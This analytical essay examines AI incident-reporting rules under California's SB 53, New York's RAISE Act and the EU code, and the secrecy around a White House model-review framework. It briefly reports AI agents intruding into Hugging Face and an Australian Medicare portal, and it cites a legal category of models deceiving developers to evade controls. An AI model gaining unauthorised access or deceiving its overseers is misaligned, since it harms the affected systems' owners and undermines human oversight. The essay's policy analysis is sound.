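Outsiders might expect the 15-day deadline to cover any serious accident with an AI model, but it does not. A "critical safety incident" has to involve one of four things:

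- someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that define it), where this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

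The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically. A lawyer could argue, with difficulty, that it met the fourth condition, but Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the state laws did not cover it.

OpenAI's dealings with Australia show the harm in not acknowledging that something has happened. In 2026 one of its agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was late in telling the government, and its apology in September could not make up for the lost time. A government that does not know about an intrusion has no particular reason to search its records for traces of one, check whether the agent changed anything or close the route the agent used, and it cannot ask the company about it.

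This delay had little safety benefit. A public announcement might have pointed other attackers to a weak portal, but a private notice to its operators would not have. OpenAI could have told them the date and the system involved, and that it was still investigating. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure also puts private notice before public announcement.

Full compliance with SB 53 might not have helped Australia either. Access to a portal that causes no injuries or catastrophic damage is probably not a critical safety incident under the law. Even if it were, the report would go to California's Office of Emergency Services and would be exempt from the state's public records law. The state may forward such reports to its legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government, but the provision doesn't mention foreign governments. A duty to notify the victim would be much simpler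 and wouldn't require publication.

### New York, Europe and enforcement

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Private citizens cannot sue a developer for breaking the law's disclosure rules, but employees can sue over retaliation. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* noted that in the law's early months the emergency office took reports through ordinary contact details because it had not yet released its official reporting system.

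As far as is publicly known, the attorney general has not yet sued anyone under the law. Developers may be complying, or the state may lack the information to tell whether they are. Outsiders cannot judge which is true because incident reports and internal risk summaries are confidential. The first annual summary of incidents should at least give the number of reports the state has reviewed, but it will not name the companies.

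The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with frontier AI laws. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, broadly follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Its accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

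Companies that sign the European code give the EU's AI Office their full safety documents and publish only summaries, where these are needed, without security details or sensitive commercial information. The public may see less than in California, but California's emergency office gets only summaries of the risks from internal models and has no standing right to the unredacted version of a public document. The ideal law would require companies to explain their redactions publicly, as California does, and to give officials the full text, as the European code does.

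Supporters of the California law accept that it is unfinished. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it as a system in which companies are trusted to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They argue that the state still needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. For redactions, the law so far relies much more on trust than on verification.

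### The White House framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials must develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers that would let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before release. The deadline was August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

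Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press points out that the final order expressly rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. A company could therefore release a model that alarmed the reviewers, and the public might never learn of their alarm.

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official says that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only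 selected companies would know the details.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is a closed one, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used the models. Officials from several agencies would take part. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether they would include foreign governments.

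Officials did not let participants scan or photograph the document, so by September the participants were essentially relying on memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before.

### How much of it needs to be secret

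There is a real security argument for keeping some of this confidential. If the government published its cyber tests, a hostile state would learn which attacks American officials thought feasible, and developers could train their models to do well on those tests. A Semafor columnist argued that the main purpose was to give the government a head start on what was coming, which could be valuable for both offensive and defensive cyber work and which "you'd want to keep private anyway". He added that there is not much to hide, because the science of testing these models is still so immature.

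That last point weakens the case for secrecy more than he seems to intend. If the framework contains few real secrets, the government loses little by publishing it. The argument also fits some parts of the scheme much better than others.

| Part of the scheme | Security case for secrecy | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Strong; they reveal which attacks officials expect, and developers could train for them | Whether an outside expert with clearance found them adequate |
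| Threshold for covered models | Fairly strong if it refers to specific capabilities | How many models have crossed it |
| Storage and access to models | Strong for locations and defences, weak for general rules | Who may use a model, and for what purposes |
| Participants and trusted partners | Weak in most cases | Their names |
| Steps, time limits and legal authority | Very weak | The full text |

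The White House has treated all of these alike, at least in public. A drug regulator can protect a manufacturer's formula while disclosing how it approves drugs. The Semafor columnist conceded that nobody would accept secret methods for approving medicines or testing car safety.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made three objections in an interview that the institute republished. She said the public would not know if companies were building potentially harmful capabilities that governments or other early users were already exploiting. She also said the public could not judge whether the government's tests were any good or see which companies and organisations were shaping the rules.

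Her third objection is the strongest, since a list of participants would rarely help an attacker. She is right about the problem in her second, but publishing the tests would be a bad solution. A few independent experts with clearances could instead examine them and publish a verdict, much as METR does with Anthropic's redactions. Her first objection is the hardest to meet, because a new capability may be an idea hazard that a government should keep quiet about for a while. Publishing how many models were reviewed, and how many of those raised serious concerns, would give people some information without revealing what the models could do.

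The secrecy also puts some AI companies at a disadvantage. Before the August meeting, Semafor noted that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to rules they had not read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published. Open models are excluded from the reviews, so their developers may not need the rules yet. But a small company building a closed model has good reason to want the same information as its largest competitors.

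### Thirty records and no text

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had requested it under FOIA and gone to court. In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes.

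On October 30 the government replied with a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index listed 30 records totalling 60 pages, and that the government withheld every record in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

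The public still learned more from the index than it had from the White House. The index lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026, and withheld under three FOIA exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within the government, such as legal advice and discussion of drafts.

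Two of these are surprising. In August an official had implied that the framework was unclassified, and staff from several companies had reviewed it in a meeting. The government may have classified all or part of the document, or shown the companies a different version. Exemption 5 mainly protects the advice and debate that come before a decision, so it is an awkward fit for a finished policy that officials have already shared with outsiders. Both claims may be justified, but the index entry alone does not show why.

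The government also claims that it cannot reasonably separate and release any part of the 30 records. That is hard to believe about the framework, since the executive order already describes roughly what it should contain. The framework is only seven pages long, so a judge could read it in about 15 minutes. Because this is a FOIA case, the judge does not face the special obstacle to reading it that the Supreme Court created in Reynolds, although courts usually defer to the government about what is properly classified. If the judge does read it, the public may at least learn whether any of it needed protection.

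Washington has also added arrangements that outsiders can examine only in part. On September 29 several large AI companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies may matter more, because the agency is expected to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November California proposed further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, to close what it considers a gap in federal oversight.

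The secret framework could also weaken California's existing public law, SB 53. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and the executive order requires the framework to include confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. A developer that accepts those terms by contract might argue that it cannot publish information California would otherwise require it to disclose. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is a real danger, because the government is withholding the terms.
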